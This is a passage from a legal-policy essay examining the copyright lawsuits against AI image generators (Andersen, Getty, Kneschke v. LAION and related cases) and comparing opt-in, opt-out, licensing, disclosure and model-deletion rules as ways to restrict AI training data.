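The second theory is a more careful version of the claim that the model contains compressed copies. It holds that if protected parts of an artist's picture remain in the model's parameters, the model file is itself an infringing copy or a derivative work. Orrick saw no objection in principle to a copy in mathematical form. He quoted a copyright treatise on the point that a film is still a film when someone puts it on videotape. But the artists have to show that the parameters contain protected parts of their pictures.

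The best evidence would be a prompt that makes the model produce a near-copy of a registered picture. Outputs that only share an artist's style are not enough. DeviantArt pointed Orrick to a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who examined 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures and obtained near-copies of 109, or about one in 3,200. Orrick declined to dismiss the claim on that basis, because the artists dispute what the study implies. Still, the figure suggests that most illustrators would struggle to prove this theory. Andersen may have a better chance if people have reposted her comics so widely that they appear many times in the training data.

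The distribution theory builds on this one. If the model contains an artist's picture, a company that distributes the model also distributes the picture. The artists therefore need the same proof of what the model contains, plus proof that the company gave copies of it to other people. The second part is easy to prove against Stability AI and Runway, which put their models online for anyone to download. Orrick let the theory proceed against Midjourney too, but it looks weaker there because Midjourney's customers receive pictures, not the model.

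Requiring proof for each picture could also hurt the class action. The companies already plan to argue that the case raises too many individual questions for one judgment to cover millions of artists.

### Inducement

Under American law, a company that encourages other people to infringe copyright can be liable for that infringement. The artists bring this claim against Stability AI and Runway, alleging both that users infringed copyright with Stable Diffusion and that the companies intended them to.

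Stability AI compared itself to the makers of video recorders, whom the Supreme Court protected in 1984 because people could also use the machines lawfully. Nobody disputes that Stable Diffusion can make non-infringing pictures, but Orrick thought the comparison failed at this stage. The artists allege that the product is built on copyrighted works and uses them whenever it runs, and Mostaque's "recreate" remark made it plausible that Stability AI had designed it that way. To win, the artists would need infringing pictures that users had made, and probably internal messages or advertising that showed what the companies intended.

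The law on this point may have become less favourable since. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement, and Midjourney is using the decision to try to narrow a suit by film studios. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that companies are still liable if they intentionally promote infringement. If the studios are right, the artists' claim should also survive, provided the artists can prove intent.

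### Artists' names and styles

Five of the artists also sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where customers used the generator, to show which styles it could produce. Andersen, Brom, Ortiz, Rutkowski and the cartoonist Julia Kaye were on the list.

The artists' first claim is false endorsement. They have to show that customers would probably think the artists had approved of Midjourney, and they could use surveys or customers' testimony to do so. Midjourney answers that Holz said the names came from Wikipedia and Magic: The Gathering. Orrick would not consider this argument yet, and noted that Midjourney's public showcase had also used the artists' names.

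The second claim concerns trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product. Kaye describes hers as three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen. Each artist must describe their look in concrete terms, and show that buyers associate it with them and that it isn't merely functional. They must also show that Midjourney shares control over the images its users make. Orrick agreed that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings", and acknowledged a treatise's observation that courts have almost always refused trademark protection for an artist's style. He let the claim continue because the artists had combined it with the list of names and an account of CLIP as a database of looks. Experts may dispute that account, since CLIP does not store pictures.

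These claims come closest to addressing the imitation that artists feared most. But if the artists won on them, Midjourney could probably comply by taking down the names and blocking them in prompts, and then keep training on the same pictures.

### The claims that failed

Orrick dismissed the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing signatures, watermarks and similar information from a work. He acknowledged that the law was unsettled, but followed a colleague who had applied this ban only to identical copies. None of the artists had shown an output identical to their own work. Orrick also rejected a claim that Stability AI's software licence falsely asserted rights in the artists' pictures.

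The contract claim against DeviantArt failed because nothing in the site's terms stopped DeviantArt from using a tool that someone else had trained on members' work. Federal copyright law preempted the unjust enrichment claims. Orrick let the artists amend those claims once more, but PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) lists as remaining only the copyright claims against all four companies and the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney.

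### What the artists want a judge to order

The proposal's second step needs a rule that makes developers get permission. In the original complaint, the artists asked for damages, legal fees and a permanent injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). The only product change they specified was a small one, that the companies include copyright information in any output incorporating a work that had carried it. They also asked for an order sufficient to "stop Defendants' unlawful conduct", but they didn't say what it should contain and didn't ask the judge to destroy any model.

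By January 2026, the plaintiffs were asking for more. In the *Joint Case Management Statement*, they seek damages and "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of every copy the companies made or used unlawfully. Their list of relief no longer includes an injunction, but they still name the possible scope of one as a question for the whole class.

An injunction could come close to a consent rule for these four companies. Orrick could forbid them to train on class members' pictures without permission, and the artists have proposed a class of everyone in the United States with a copyright in a picture the companies trained on. The companies could still train on other pictures. Orrick would not have to grant an injunction even if the artists won, because a 2006 Supreme Court decision requires plaintiffs seeking one to show that money would not be enough and that an injunction would not harm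 the public interest.

Whether a judge would order the models destroyed depends largely on the second theory. The downloaded training pictures are clearly copies, so Orrick could order the companies to delete them. For him to order a model deleted, the artists would probably have to prove that it contains their work. A company that lost only on training might have to delete its pictures but be allowed to keep the model it had made from them.

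Damages are the most likely remedy and could be very large. Statutory damages, which a plaintiff can claim without proving a loss, normally start at $750 per registered work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The artists say the class numbers in the millions. If one million works qualified, the minimum would be $750 million. The artists also say investors valued Stability AI at about $1 billion in October 2022. A judgment of that size could close the company without requiring other developers to get artists' consent, and the developers that safety advocates fear most could afford to pay far more.

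A victory before Orrick would bind only the companies in the case. To bind other judges in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, the artists would have to win again in the federal appeals court for the western states. They would also have to win on the training theory. If they won only on their other theories, developers could still train without permission by preventing memorisation, keeping their models on their own servers and leaving artists' names out of their advertising.

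### The timetable

As of January 2026, Orrick had scheduled the summary judgment hearing, where he may rule on fair use, for 4 November 2026 and a jury trial for 5 April 2027. In February 2026 he moved the hearing to 17 February 2027, which put the case last of the seven that ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed as candidates for the next fair-use ruling. On 28 September 2026 he postponed the hearing again, over Stability AI's opposition, to 29 September 2027, and the trial no longer has a date. PayAuthors quotes him as telling the parties, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

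If the judge keeps to this schedule, the hearing will take place four years and eight months after the artists sued. He will also decide then whether the artists may represent a class. Judges in other cases, most of them about text or music, will probably have done much to settle the law by then.

The artists caused some of the delay themselves. In January they said they wanted more time partly because they had trouble finding a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify. Safety advocates might have helped with more than money, since many know the field and some have left AI companies. The artists' opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.

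The companies have spent time and money defending the case, but it has also burdened the artists, who have much less to spend. By January 2026, Runway had produced about 167,000 pages of documents and Midjourney about 79,000. The eight artists who remained in the case had produced about 180,000, more than any of the companies.

The lawsuit also hasn't visibly slowed the products. Midjourney was testing version 4 of its model when the artists sued. A September 2026 court order in the studios' case covers the training data for versions 4 through 8.

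### The studios and EVOX

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed on 4 September. The court has combined the two cases. The studios complain mainly about outputs, especially pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. They therefore avoid the artists' greatest difficulty, because a recognisable Darth Vader reproduces a character that Disney owns and not just a style.

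The order reported in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train those five versions into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The artists had to fight for over a year to get anything beyond LAION. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge also ordered the studios to hand over some information about how they use AI. Companies that use AI are unlikely to want its development stopped, whatever they think of Midjourney.

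EVOX Productions, a company that photographs cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in California. It accuses them of training AI on at least 100,000 of its photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. An owner with a catalogue that large can have a case worth bringing without a class action. If every photograph counted as a separate work and EVOX had registered them in time, statutory damages would start at $75 million. But EVOX's business is selling pictures, so a licence fee might well satisfy it.

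## Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images was in a stronger position than the artists who sued in California. It licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses in more than 200 countries, and Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a garbled version of Getty's watermark. On 16 January 2023, three days after the artists sued, Getty sent Stability AI a formal letter of claim, and then sued in London. Getty lost most of the case, and its main claim failed because it could not show that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom.

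### The training claim

Getty alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the company admitted that the English part of LAION-5B listed about 12.3 million of Getty's images, roughly one entry in 190, and that it had trained on at least some works to which Getty claimed the rights. British law has an exception for copying works to analyse them by computer, but only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain probably needs permission.

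But British copyright restricts only copying that takes place in the UK. Stability AI is an English company, but it rented a cluster of computers from Amazon and gave remote access to two researchers from CompVis, the German university group behind the model. The training software stored the pictures on Amazon's servers and copied them briefly into the memory of the graphics chips, apparently in the United States. At the trial in June 2025, shortly before closing submissions, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and withdrew the claim.

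Getty also dropped its claim about infringing outputs, because Stability AI had by then blocked the prompts that produced them. It dropped a related claim under the separate right that protects databases as well. In a short High Court ruling from December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith required the final order to record that Getty had fought these claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that no one could later suggest she had decided them. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether training on copyrighted pictures in the UK is lawful.

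### Is a model an "article"?

The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made. A typical offender is a wholesaler of pirated discs. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an importer or distributor is liable if the thing is an "article" and an "infringing copy", and if they know or have reason to believe that it is an infringing copy.

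Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The judge has to treat the article as if it had been made in the UK, so a pirate cannot escape liability by pressing discs in another country.

Getty applied this rule to a file of model parameters. People in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion, so it had been imported. Making it had involved copying Getty's pictures, which would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in Britain. Getty therefore argued that the file was an infringing copy, though it did not claim that the file contained any of its pictures. If the argument had succeeded, Getty would have recovered much of what it lost when it dropped the training claim.

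Stability AI replied that an article has to be a physical object, but Smith disagreed. The Act does not define "article", which people use for clothes but also for newspaper articles and articles of faith, so she looked at the context. Section 17 defines copying to include "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape. British judges generally apply a statute to later technology unless its wording ties it to its own time, and Smith saw no reason to treat cloud storage differently from a disk. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever someone made and traded electronic copies of their work electronically.

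Getty called this part of the ruling "a powerful precedent", Press Gazette reported. The precedent helps a rights holder only if the file is also an infringing copy.

### Is it an "infringing copy"?

Getty argued from the word "making" that section 27 is about how someone made a thing, regardless of what it contains afterwards. Getty cited a 2004 case brought by Sony, in which a judge held that a memory chip was an infringing copy even though it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second.

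Smith drew the opposite conclusion from that case. The chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the data. An infringing copy must have been a copy at some point, even if it later stops being one, because Parliament chose the word "copy" deliberately. Training on Getty's pictures had changed the model's parameters, but on the evidence the parameters had never contained the pictures. An expert confirmed that the model file was far too small to store all its training pictures. Smith described the parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

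Getty's barrister warned that companies could then infringe abroad and import the results. Smith answered that Parliament cannot have meant the rule to cover something that is not a copy.

The wording of section 27 gives Getty's reading some support, but that reading could apply very broadly. Under it, a history book might be an infringing copy because its author had photocopied too many library books while writing it. Getty sought to distinguish the two cases by stressing that training makes the copies and the model at the same time, but Smith did not think the timing was enough.

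Her conclusion also depends on Getty's choice not to argue that Stable Diffusion had memorised Getty's pictures. The expert witnesses agreed that the model can memorise pictures and reproduce some of them almost exactly, but Getty offered no evidence that this had happened with any of its own. A photographer who could prove that the model had memorised their work would have a much simpler case.

### The watermarks and the bill

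Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Smith found that early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed its marks by putting watermarks resembling those of Getty and its subsidiary iStock on generated pictures. She relied on a few example images and could not tell how often this had happened. For two later versions, she found no evidence that any UK user had produced such a watermark. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and refused additional damages. Stability AI has since retired the models concerned. Developers can avoid this problem without asking anyone for permission by filtering watermarked pictures out of the training data.

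Each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). That is about 200 times the $45,000 Remmelt Ellen sought to prepare a European copyright case.

### The appeal

Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because the point was new, important and open to reasonable disagreement among lawyers. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing, which took place in the week of 9 November 2026. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened. Stability AI answered that any wider liability is a matter for Parliament. Judgment is likely late in 2026 or early in 2027.

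The law firm Slaughter and May notes that if Getty wins on this point, the Court of Appeal will have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. The judges' answer might show what they think of training in general. That could matter more than the ruling on imports to anyone who hopes for a consent rule.

Smith also set out the facts she would have relied on if she had read the law differently, in case the Court of Appeal disagreed with her. She found that downloads onto British computers were imports, and that there had perhaps been millions. She also found that Stability AI knew enough to be liable. In June 2022, two months before the public release, Emad Mostaque and others at the company had discussed a possible "PR/legal fight" that might leave them able to train only on public domain data.

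DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service for making pictures, runs on servers outside the UK, and customers receive pictures but never a copy of the model. Getty accepted that using the service does not import anything, and Smith held that such a service could never amount to secondary infringement.

| How the developer trains and supplies the model | Position after the High Court ruling | Position if Getty wins its appeal |
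|---|---|---|
| Trains in the UK | Training may infringe; no ruling yet | Training may infringe, perhaps with guidance from the appeal judges |
| Trains abroad, lets people in the UK download the model | No secondary infringement unless the model has contained a copy | Possible secondary infringement |
| Trains abroad, runs the model on servers abroad | No secondary infringement | No secondary infringement |

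Getty's argument applies only to models that someone brings into the UK. Complete Music Update, a music trade publication, overstated its scope when it wrote that the argument would have let copyright owners act against AI platforms in the UK wherever the platforms had trained their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable models mainly as hosted services, which people use without downloading the model. A win for Getty would therefore mostly affect developers who let the public download their models, and might give them a reason to stop. Some safety advocates would welcome that, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copies of it, but it would do little to slow the companies that worry them most.

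### Training abroad

For now, companies that train their models abroad "face little legal threat" in the UK, according to *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025). A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons agreed, provided that the model does not store or reproduce its training data. The lawyer added that rights holders can still sue in the country where the copying took place. How much this helps them depends on that country's law.

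Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis since 2019, under article 30-4 of its Copyright Act. Copyright owners cannot withdraw this permission merely by objecting. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, for example because the owner sells the same material as a database for analysis. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs also considers that the exception does not cover training meant to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. A developer may therefore need permission to fine-tune a model to copy one illustrator's pictures, but probably not to scrape billions of pictures for general training.

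Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, including by businesses, and copyright owners cannot forbid this by contract. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it cannot bypass a paywall. Unlike Japan's exception, Singapore's has no general test of harm to the owner. A company could train a model in Singapore on pictures from the open web, run it on servers there and sell access to British customers. Under British law as it stands, artists would have few grounds to sue unless the outputs copied their work.

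A Munich court has found a way to rule on AI training done abroad. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes how GEMA, the German music rights society, sued the American song generator Suno in Germany. The judges decided that German law on collecting societies let them rule on copying in the United States. They then analysed American fair use over 30 pages and found that the training there had infringed copyright. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

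This is a narrow exception to the territorial gap. An illustrator suing alone might not be able to use a provision about collecting societies. More importantly, the judges applied American law to the American copying, so a German consent rule would not have covered it. If Suno's training had been lawful under American law, GEMA would have lost this part of its case.

Lawmakers can also set conditions on selling a model rather than on training it. The EU's AI Act moves in this direction by expecting companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to respect rights holders' opt-outs wherever they train them.

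The gap also matters less for some developers than for others. Stability AI could rent computers abroad as easily as at home, but a company that trains frontier models needs enormous data centres that it cannot move quickly. Many of these are in the United States, so an American consent rule would be harder to escape than a British one, though it would give companies a reason to build their next data centre elsewhere.

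### The American case

Getty's other lawsuit avoids the question of where training took place. In London, Stability AI had defended itself partly by arguing that the model was trained on the works in the United States, which would be hard for it to deny now. Getty sued the company in Delaware in February 2023, then refiled in San Francisco in August 2025 after a long dispute over the Delaware court's jurisdiction. Most of Getty's claims survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026. The trial is set for January 2028, five years after Getty's first letter.

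Getty plans to use findings of fact from London in the American case. The internal messages about copyright could help Getty show that any infringement was wilful, which would raise the maximum damages. But Stability AI can use the London judgment too, especially Smith's finding that the model does not store Getty's pictures.

Fair use will probably be the main issue, and Judge Orrick is due to hear arguments in the artists' case about three months before Getty's trial. Getty has an advantage over most illustrators because it already sells licences in a market that unlicensed training might damage, although American judges have disagreed about whether lost fees for AI training count as market harm. Rights holders therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to license their work to some AI companies while suing others.

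### What Getty sells

In the London case, Getty denied that it was trying to curtail the development of AI, and its business makes this easy to believe. In 2023 it launched an image generator with the chipmaker Nvidia, trained on Getty's licensed stock pictures. Getty advertises the generator as "commercially safe". *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) notes that this claim becomes more persuasive as people worry more about the legal risks of web scraping. A consent rule would help Getty both as a seller of pictures and as an AI developer that already has permission.

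In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement with OpenAI, the company that the first LessWrong proposal had suggested suing. Getty's pictures will appear in ChatGPT's search results, but users will still have to buy a licence from Getty to reproduce them. The full terms are not public, but OpenAI is not allowed to train on the pictures. Getty has a similar agreement with the search company Perplexity. Craig Peters, Getty's chief executive, said the OpenAI agreement would make AI search "more useful and more trustworthy".

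Getty withheld training rights, which might at least please an ally who wanted less AI development. But Getty has a commercial reason to withhold them, since training could improve products that compete with its own, and a high enough price might change its mind. Its rival Shutterstock, which it had planned to merge with until July 2026, has pursued partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon.

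Individual artists have much less bargaining power. Gould cites surveys by DACS, a British society that manages rights for visual artists, which found that 96 percent of artists had not given permission for AI training and nearly two-thirds did not know whether developers had used their work. The median artist's income was £12,500 in 2024. Gould proposes that societies such as DACS sell developers blanket licences and pass the fees on to their members.

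Blanket licences could help artists considerably, but they would also remove much of the burden on developers that safety advocates were counting on. A consent rule is most burdensome when a developer has to find and negotiate with millions of separate owners. If a few collecting societies and picture libraries can sign for most of them, the developer can pay for the licences and continue. Safety advocates who hoped to slow AI development would therefore have reason to oppose the arrangement most useful to many poorly paid artists.

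Safety advocates and Getty could agree more easily on transparency. After the London ruling, Getty urged governments to make developers disclose more about their training, because even a company its size had struggled to protect its work without such rules. Disclosure would help artists find out whether they have a case and help outsiders learn more about how companies build their models. Safety advocates could campaign for it without paying for a lawsuit.

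## What artists asked for, and what each consent rule would require

After losing most of its London case, Getty asked governments for more disclosure. Artists have asked lawmakers for more than that, including payment and a right to refuse. Safety advocates who hoped to slow AI development needed a rule that would keep works out of training or make them expensive to use. Only some of the artists' demands would do either.

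### Consent, credit and payment

Ortiz (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that AI companies had used artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation". A month earlier, the Graphic Artists Guild (2023) had based its position on the same three demands. The demands often appear together, but a lawmaker could grant any one without the others. For example, a developer can pay an artist who never consented, and an artist can consent to training without being paid.

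Credit is the hardest to arrange because each training picture slightly adjusts the same parameters, so nobody can reliably name the artists behind a particular output. None of Ortiz's proposals to Congress tried to solve this. She asked Congress to let agencies order the disclosure of training data and restrict what companies may train on, and to create a right to sue for statutory damages. She also wanted experts who had never worked for AI companies to help write the rules, to keep those companies from capturing the regulators. Remmelt Ellen distrusted AI regulation for much the same reason.

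A month later, Ortiz (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, added a request for a tax on companies that replace jobs with generative AI. She also said that developers should have to publish records of their training data, with no exceptions. Finally, she wanted a copyright registration to be sufficient for a lawsuit if the artist obtained it before trial. That rule might have saved her own copyright claim, which Judge Orrick dismissed less than three months later because she had not registered her pictures.

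Ortiz said repeatedly that she was not opposed to AI. She wanted developers to build it with permission, and she told the senators that the country could benefit from the technology while respecting the people whose data it needs. Her testimony did not call for delaying the most capable models as a goal in itself, as a safety advocate might.

The best-known joint demand came in October 2024 from Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had run the audio team at Stability AI. He resigned in 2023 because the company claimed that training on creative work without paying was fair use. His one-sentence statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works for training "a major, unjust threat" to the people who made them and says it "must not be permitted". Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry "Unlicensed Use of Creative Works" to Train AI* lists painters, photographers and illustrators among the early signatories,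 and Publishers Weekly later put the total at nearly 50,000. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that the Concept Art Association also signed.

The word "unlicensed" helps explain how so many people could sign. People can object to unlicensed training because they would never let a developer use their work, or because they are waiting for a good offer.

### Where artists disagree

Ortiz wrote that she would prefer her work never to be used for AI training. Groups representing more than 100,000 British artists, illustrators and photographers were open to licensing, according to a joint statement reported by The Art Newspaper (2025). They wanted settlements for past use, disclosure of datasets and fair licensing agreements, and they wanted unauthorised scraping to end.

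Most creators probably lean toward the British groups' view. Newton-Rex cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95 percent said developers must ask permission and 93 percent wanted payment. Nearly everyone who wanted to be asked also wanted to be paid, so safety advocates should not assume that creators who support consent plan to refuse it.

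Visual Artists Ireland is more accommodating still, telling members to use whatever opt-outs the law provides and calling voluntary opt-in licensing the ideal long-term solution. Some artists reject the complaint altogether. In a letter published by Creative Commons, artists who work with generative AI object to critics calling their art "data theft" and point out that all artists build on earlier ideas and genres.

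A consent rule based on copyright also gives the decision to whoever owns the copyright, who is often not the artist. Film and game studios usually own the pictures that concept artists make for them, so a developer that wanted Ortiz's designs for a Marvel film would normally have to ask Marvel's owner, Disney. Disney could also train its own model on them. The Concept Art Association therefore hired a lawyer to write contract terms for artists, according to Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*. One person interviewed in that piece doubted that studios would accept a complete ban on training.

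### Five rules compared

The demands translate into five possible rules. One is a licence covering many works at once, either compulsory or collective. Under a compulsory licence, the law sets a fee and the owner cannot refuse. Under a collective licence, a society such as DACS negotiates for its members, who can usually withdraw their work.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can check | Effect on training data |
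|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Get permission for each work before training | Rights holders, if they can find out what the developer used | Limits the amount: a work stays out unless its owner agrees |
| Opt-out | Look for refusals and leave those works out | Website owners can see which crawlers visit, but cannot trace copies elsewhere | Limits the amount a little, because few owners refuse |
| Compulsory or collective licence | Pay a fee and report what it used | The collecting society, if it may audit the developer | Adds a cost; owners can keep works out only if the licence is voluntary |
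| Disclosure | Publish its sources, or show its records to rights holders | Regulators, and anyone who recognises their own work | Adds a small cost and a greater risk of lawsuits |
| Deletion | Destroy the model, then retrain without the disputed works | A court or regulator with access to the company's files | Adds cost and delay; limits the amount only if the works stay out of later models |

Opt-in would restrict data most because developers would have to leave out every picture whose owner hasn't given permission. Many owners will never answer a developer's email, and the owners of a large share of the pictures on the web are unknown. An opt-out rule would let developers train on all of those pictures. For a safety advocate, the default therefore matters more than how many artists feel strongly about AI.

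The effect of a licence depends on its price. At one cent a picture, the 2.32 billion English entries in LAION-5B would cost about $23 million, which a large developer could easily afford. At a dollar each, they would cost $2.3 billion. Artists' groups have an interest in setting a price that developers will pay, since they earn nothing from a developer that doesn't buy a licence.

The other rules are hard to enforce without disclosure, though disclosure alone keeps no picture out of a model. Artists found their work in Stable Diffusion's training data only because LAION had published its list of links. Ortiz complained that AI companies had become far more secretive since 2023, so an artist today might have a right to refuse but no way of knowing whether a developer had ignored it.

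### Why opt-outs fail in practice

Newton-Rex, who has run opt-out schemes for AI companies, told The Guardian that even the best of them "get missed by most people who have the chance to opt out". He has a stake in the argument because he now heads Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies models trained with permission.

*The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) describes a deal that let Stability AI train on the catalogue of AudioSparx, a music library. Only 10 percent of the library's members opted out. When the online course company Udemy gave teachers a limited time to opt out, many heard about it after the period had closed. Most opt-outs rely on a website's robots.txt file. The internet company Cloudflare found in July 2024 that four of the ten busiest sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, but only 16 percent of the top 100 and 3 percent of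 the top million did. An illustrator's portfolio site is much more likely to be in the last group.

Low take-up of opt-outs could also mean that most people don't mind. Newton-Rex answers this with polls like the Australian one, and with Cloudflare's report that 85 percent of the customers who take any action on AI crawlers block them. This evidence doesn't quite settle the question, because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort and people who bother to change a setting are more likely to be annoyed. But even if many of the people who didn't opt out were indifferent, teachers who learned of Udemy's scheme too late had no real choice.

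Artists who do opt out face a second difficulty, because their pictures can appear on many websites and a robots.txt file protects only the one it sits on. Rasin (2025) gives the example of an artist who blocks crawlers on her own site but whose work also appears on Instagram, where she does not control the settings. Artists can instead put the refusal in the picture's metadata, but social networks often strip metadata out. X, for example, removes some of it on upload. Newton-Rex tried to list everywhere his music and writing had appeared, from MySpace and Bebo to two sheet music publishers, and assumed he had forgotten some.

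Site owners also have to keep track of new crawlers, which developers regularly launch under new names. An owner can block every crawler to be safe, but AI companies increasingly run search engines too, so the site may lose visitors.

Finally, an opt-out applies only to future training. As Newton-Rex points out, no scheme has required companies to retrain existing models without the opted-out works. Companies also train new models on synthetic data, which older models generated. A picture can therefore go on influencing new models after its owner has opted out, without being copied again.

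### Deleting a model

Ortiz testified that opting out after training was useless, because the only practical way to make a large model forget particular pictures was to destroy it and start from scratch. According to a footnote in her testimony, the legal name for this remedy is "algorithmic disgorgement", and the Federal Trade Commission had already used it.

Ortiz's example was Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the software as well as the photos. The commission acted under consumer protection law, so an artist cannot simply invoke the same precedent. Ortiz also cited the commission's use of this deletion remedy under children's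 online privacy law.

American copyright law also lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, and of plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. Rights holders could argue that a model that reproduces their pictures on request works like a film negative. That would be harder to argue for an artist whose work the model has not memorised. The plaintiffs in *Andersen v. Stability AI* have asked for the destruction of copies, but their request does not mention models.

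Of the five rules, deletion comes closest to what safety advocates wanted, because it can take a capable model out of use. The threat of deletion might also make developers police themselves, as the commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed.

But an order to delete a model usually comes late. Midjourney went from version 4 to version 8 while the artists waited for a ruling, so deleting the version they first complained about would do the company little harm. A judge would also have to decide what to do about later models trained on that version's outputs. And when a developer has released a model for download, as Stability AI did, other people's copies remain. Deletion would hurt a company most if it covered the newest model and barred the company from using the same data again, but judges may hesitate to impose that on a product with millions of users.

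### The EU exception

Ellen thought in 2023 that artists had a stronger case in the European Union than in the United States. The directive he relied on contains two exceptions for text and data mining, and Germany has written both into its Copyright Act. Section 60d lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, whether or not the owners object. Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works, including for profit, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online works, that reservation must be machine-readable.

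The photographer Robert Kneschke's suit against LAION has become the main test of both. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked for an injunction.

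The Hamburg Regional Court ruled against him on 27 September 2024, finding that LAION had copied the photograph but could rely on the research exception. The most important step in its reasoning, reproduced in English in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), was that creating a dataset to give away for free is a non-commercial purpose, even if others later use it commercially. The judges also suggested, without having to decide, that a reservation in plain language might count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret ordinary sentences.

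Kneschke appealed, and came away worse off. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court held that LAION could rely on both exceptions. The court's reasoning, as summarised in a press release translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), has four main steps:

1. Comparing a picture with its description is an automated analysis that produces information, so it is text and data mining. The court did not need to decide whether training a model is too.
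2. The agency's terms did not count as a reservation, because Kneschke had not shown that software could read them in 2021.
3. LAION is a research organisation. Commercial developers can use its dataset, but that comes with making results available to everyone.
4. The copying did no undue harm to Kneschke's interests as the owner.

Ortiz had warned senators about the third step in August 2023, when she urged the United States not to adopt an exception like the EU's. She described how a company can get its data from a research body that benefits from the exception, which critics call "data laundering", and testified that Stability AI had funded LAION. The Hamburg rulings allow the research body's part of this arrangement. They don't decide whether Stability AI acted lawfully when it downloaded the pictures again to train a commercial product.

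The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that downloading the picture was a reproduction and said the question was whether an exception justified it, according to a news agency report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had looked at one picture and one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the check a textbook example of data mining.

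Koch added that if EU law left the point open, his court would have to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to do so. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the small German site Zeitgeistish, is the only published source that gives a date for their decision, 17 December 2026. A referral would probably add more than a year.

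### Was Europe the better place to sue?

Ellen had relied on the rule that exceptions to copyright may not unreasonably harm the owner of a work. The appeal judges in Hamburg applied that rule and found that LAION had complied with it. But their case concerned a list of links, and a generator that sells pictures in competition with Kneschke's would be harder to defend.

A month before the Hamburg appeal ruling, a Munich court had given Ellen's view more support. In GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics, it held that section 44b covers copies made while preparing training data but not those made when training the model, because training goes beyond preparing for data mining (Gesetze Bayern 2025, editors' summary). If the appeal court agrees, commercial developers could need permission for at least some copying in Germany even when the owner has not opted out. That would be close to the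 consent rule Ellen wanted. However, GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced its members' lyrics, and few illustrators have similar evidence.

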